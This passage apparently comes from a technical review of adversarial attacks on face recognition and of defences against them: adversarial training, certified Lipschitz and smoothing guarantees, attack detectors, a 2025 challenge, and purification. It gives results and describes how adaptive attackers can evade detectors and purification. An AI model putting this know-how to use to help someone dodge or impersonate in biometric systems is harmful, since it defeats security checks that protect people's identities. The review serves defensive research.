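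The table shows how often a ResNet still matched LFW photos of the same person, at a threshold that accepts one stranger in a hundred. The attacker had full access to the defended network. In a separate study, 181 people judged pairs of photos, some altered by the same attacks.

| Attack and limit | Correct answers from people | Undefended network | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 85% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
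| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8% | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2% | 70.8% | 84.3% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33.2% | 39.5% | 50.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9% | 71.8% | 86.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0% | 33.8% | 47.2% |

StyleAT helped against every attack in the table, including DiffPrivate, which was not used in training. It did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photos (the difference between 99.1% and 99.5% is a single pair). The gains were smaller on the second dataset, VGG-Face, where accuracy against BoundStyle at its highest limit rose only from 34.6% to 35.3%.

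The human results make the strongest attacks hard to interpret. At a BoundStyle limit of 3, participants judged in two thirds of their answers that the photos showed different people. If the edit has changed who the person appears to be, a failed match is arguably correct. On the mildest attack, which is the fairest test, StyleAT cut failures from 14 to 5 out of 216 pairs, but the confidence intervals overlap because there are so few pairs.

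StyleAT helped much less when the attacker knew about the defence. In a test with a network called RepVGG and the DiffPrivate attack at its highest limit, the undefended network recognised 38.0% of faces. The network defended with StyleAT recognised 88.9% when the attacker had computed the changes on the undefended network, but 50.0% when the attacker had used the defended one. The apparent benefit therefore fell from 51 percentage points to 12.

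Hiding the network would give little protection against BoundStyle. When Shapira and colleagues moved its altered photos between seven undefended networks, the attack kept 76% of its white-box success rate on LFW and 86% on VGG-Face, compared with 43% and 68% for DiffPrivate. Shapira and colleagues did not test impersonation, so it is unknown whether StyleAT would stop someone from getting into another person's account.

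Training networks on adversarial patches as a defence improved their resistance to DiffPrivate, which adds some faint noise along with its visible edits, but mostly made them slightly more vulnerable to BoundStyle. Training against one type of change does not reliably protect against another.

### What a guarantee can prove

Attacks can only show that a harmful change exists. To prove that none exists within a certain size, researchers limit how quickly the embedding can change. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if

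$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image and every change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this approach, notes that networks built from most standard layers have some such constant, but that after ordinary training nobody knows its value. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) explains why the constant matters. Without a limit on it, an arbitrarily small change to the image could cause an arbitrarily large change in the embedding, so a safe distance in feature space guarantees nothing about the image.

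With a known $L$, the guarantee for a recognition system follows in one step. If a stranger's embedding is at distance $D$ from the victim's template and the threshold is $T$, the attacker has to close a gap of $D-T$. No change smaller than

$$\frac{D-T}{L}$$

can do this. For dodging, the corresponding limit is $(T-D)/L$. The result holds for every possible attack, including adaptive ones and ones that nobody has invented yet. It applies to one photo and one template at a time, so a stranger who already resembles the victim gets a smaller guarantee.

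Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $L$ is 1 and the threshold is 60 degrees, which is a straight-line distance of 1. A stranger at 90 degrees is at a distance of 1.414, so any change to the image with an $L_2$ norm below 0.414 is guaranteed not to produce a match. Spread evenly over a 112 by 112 colour image, a change of 0.414 is about half a brightness level per value. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels is about 15 times as large, so the guarantee would not cover it.

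A smaller $L$ would give a larger guarantee, but it would also limit how far apart the network can place ordinary photos of different people. In principle, if two people's photos typically differ by 50 brightness levels per value, the network could still separate them by 90 degrees with an $L$ of only about 0.04. But it is difficult to train a network that comes anywhere near this limit and still recognises people.

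Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, applied this approach to open-set face recognition, using networks with $L = 1$. Typical face recognition training gave only very small guarantees, so they proposed a training method that gave larger ones. They describe their implementation as a proof of concept. *LipSim* (2023) uses a similar network to measure how alike two images look, with a proven limit on how much a small change to an image can alter the cosine distance.

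Randomised smoothing, which came up earlier for edits to facial attributes, works with an existing network. Here the system adds random noise to many copies of the photo and averages their embeddings:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(x+z)\big].$$

A small change to the photo hardly alters the mixture of noisy copies, so the average can't move far. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) proves this for image search. If the embeddings have length 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged embedding can move by at most

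$$2\Big(2\Phi\Big(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise of 64 brightness levels, which is very heavy, would keep the movement below the gap of 0.414 only for changes averaging less than a fifth of a level per value. Even this is generous, because averaging also shortens the embeddings and so reduces the gap itself. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but make the faces harder to recognise.

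*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova et al., 2022) derives guarantees for unit-length embeddings, which most face recognition systems use. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2024) gives a guarantee for voice recordings that holds for any added sound with a small enough $L_2$ norm.

None of these guarantees applies to an attack outside its budget. Patterned glasses change a few pixels a great deal, and BoundStyle changes the whole face. Kim and colleagues tried their 100-score attack on adversarially trained and certified face networks. The attack generates a new face from scratch, so guarantees about small changes to an image don't cover it.

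### Detecting an altered face

A detector tries to reject altered photos without changing the recognition network. Massoli and colleagues looked for signs of an attack inside the network. An altered photo shows the attacker's face but produces an embedding like the victim's, so at some point in the network its features must shift from resembling the attacker's to resembling the victim's in an unusual way.

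Their detector records the features after each of the network's 16 blocks and measures their distance to a representative example of each of the 500 people in the dataset. This gives 8,000 numbers describing the photo's path through the network. A second, small network then classifies the path as natural or adversarial. The researchers tried a simple feed-forward network and an LSTM, a type of network that processes the distances in block order.

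The detectors were trained only on label attacks, then tested on feature attacks. Their performance is reported as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random altered photo a higher suspicion score than a random natural one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The best detector for targeted feature attacks scored 0.980. On untargeted attacks, which succeed if the system returns any wrong identity, the same detector scored 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. An LSTM came closest to handling both, scoring 0.972 on targeted attacks and 0.700 on untargeted attacks, the best untargeted result.

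Untargeted attacks are probably harder to detect because they tend to make the system misidentify the person as a lookalike, so the network's activations are never very unusual. Impersonation may also be harder to detect when the attacker chooses a victim they already resemble.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector. One who did could add the detector's suspicion score $s(x)$ to the objective and minimise both:

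$$\min_{\|x-x_1\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ D\big(f(x),f(x_2)\big)+\lambda\,s(x).$$

The distances and the detector are all differentiable, so the usual gradient methods would work against them, but Massoli and colleagues did not try this. Zhong and Deng warn that attackers who know a detection method can easily break it, and they cite work in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors.

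### The 2025 challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes the best recent comparison of defences, a competition with one track for detectors and another for recognition systems. The organisers used a public ArcFace model to make all the adversarial photos and kept the test photos secret, so the teams faced transferred attacks that were not tuned to their defences.

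The winning detector missed 0.19% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.47% of genuine photos. Its designers trained it to recognise each of ten types of attack separately, then added up the scores. Another team's detector flagged only 0.43% of genuine photos but missed 8.73% of attacks.

These are good results, but a false alarm rate of 3.47% is high. The best algorithm in NIST's comparison of visa and border photos wrongly rejects only 0.14% of genuine pairs, so adding the winning detector would multiply wrongful rejections by about 25. If one login in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 350 would signal a real attack.

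In the recognition track, the winning team blurred each photo before passing it to FaceNet. The second-placed team cleaned the photos with an image restoration network, and the last-placed team used adversarial training. The table shows the equal error rate on unaltered photos, followed by attack success rates.

| Test | Blur | Restoration | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos (EER) | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
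| Impersonation, gradients from rescaled photos | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |
| Impersonation, noise in patches | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Dodging, gradients from rescaled photos | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Dodging, noise in patches | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Dodging, grid of black lines | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Dodging, altered leading bit of pixel values | 81.8% | 100.0% | 95.0% |

Tremoço and colleagues attribute much of the winning result to the blur, but they do not report how FaceNet performed without it. FaceNet was also the hardest target in the Adv-TGD tests, so the choice of network may have mattered as much as the blur.

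The poor result for adversarial training is equally hard to interpret. The system had an equal error rate of 39% on unaltered photos, so it could barely recognise anyone. Its failure is stronger evidence of a weakness in that network than in adversarial training, which did best on TALFW.

The last two attacks in the table are crude, visible and do not use gradients, yet they were the most effective at dodging recognition. A quality check might reject a face covered in black lines. The best detectors were also worse at detecting the grid than the gradient attacks.

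### Cleaning the photo

Purification tries to remove the perturbation and recover the original face. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*, point out that cleaning every photo can cause the system to reject more genuine users. Some systems therefore clean only the photos that a detector has flagged, but they leave any adversarial photo the detector misses uncleaned.

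Shapira and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a photo and then removes it with a diffusion model. It raised recognition accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. BoundStyle's changes are mostly large and smooth, such as an older face or different lighting, so removing fine noise leaves them in place and may damage useful details.

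The attacker in these tests ignored the purification step. An adaptive attacker would include it in the gradient calculation and average over several runs to deal with the random noise, much as physical attacks average over simulated photos. This takes more computing time, so purification could still slow an attack.

### How hard did the attacker try?

Even an attacker who knows about the defence can overestimate it by stopping too early. Shapira and colleagues ran DiffPrivate for different numbers of steps against an undefended network. After 10 steps the network still recognised 98.2% of faces and would have seemed almost immune, but after 70 steps it recognised 41.7%.

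A convincing test therefore runs the attack until more steps no longer improve it, starts from several random points, and computes gradients through every part of the defence. It also includes transferred and query-based attacks, which can succeed when misleading gradients cause a direct attack to fail. For biometric systems, the attack should target the embedding, and the test should measure success at the threshold the operator would use. The MTER and StyleAT tests meet some of these conditions, since both used gradients from the defended network. But MTER's attack was short, and StyleAT's threshold accepted one stranger in a hundred, far more than a bank would allow.
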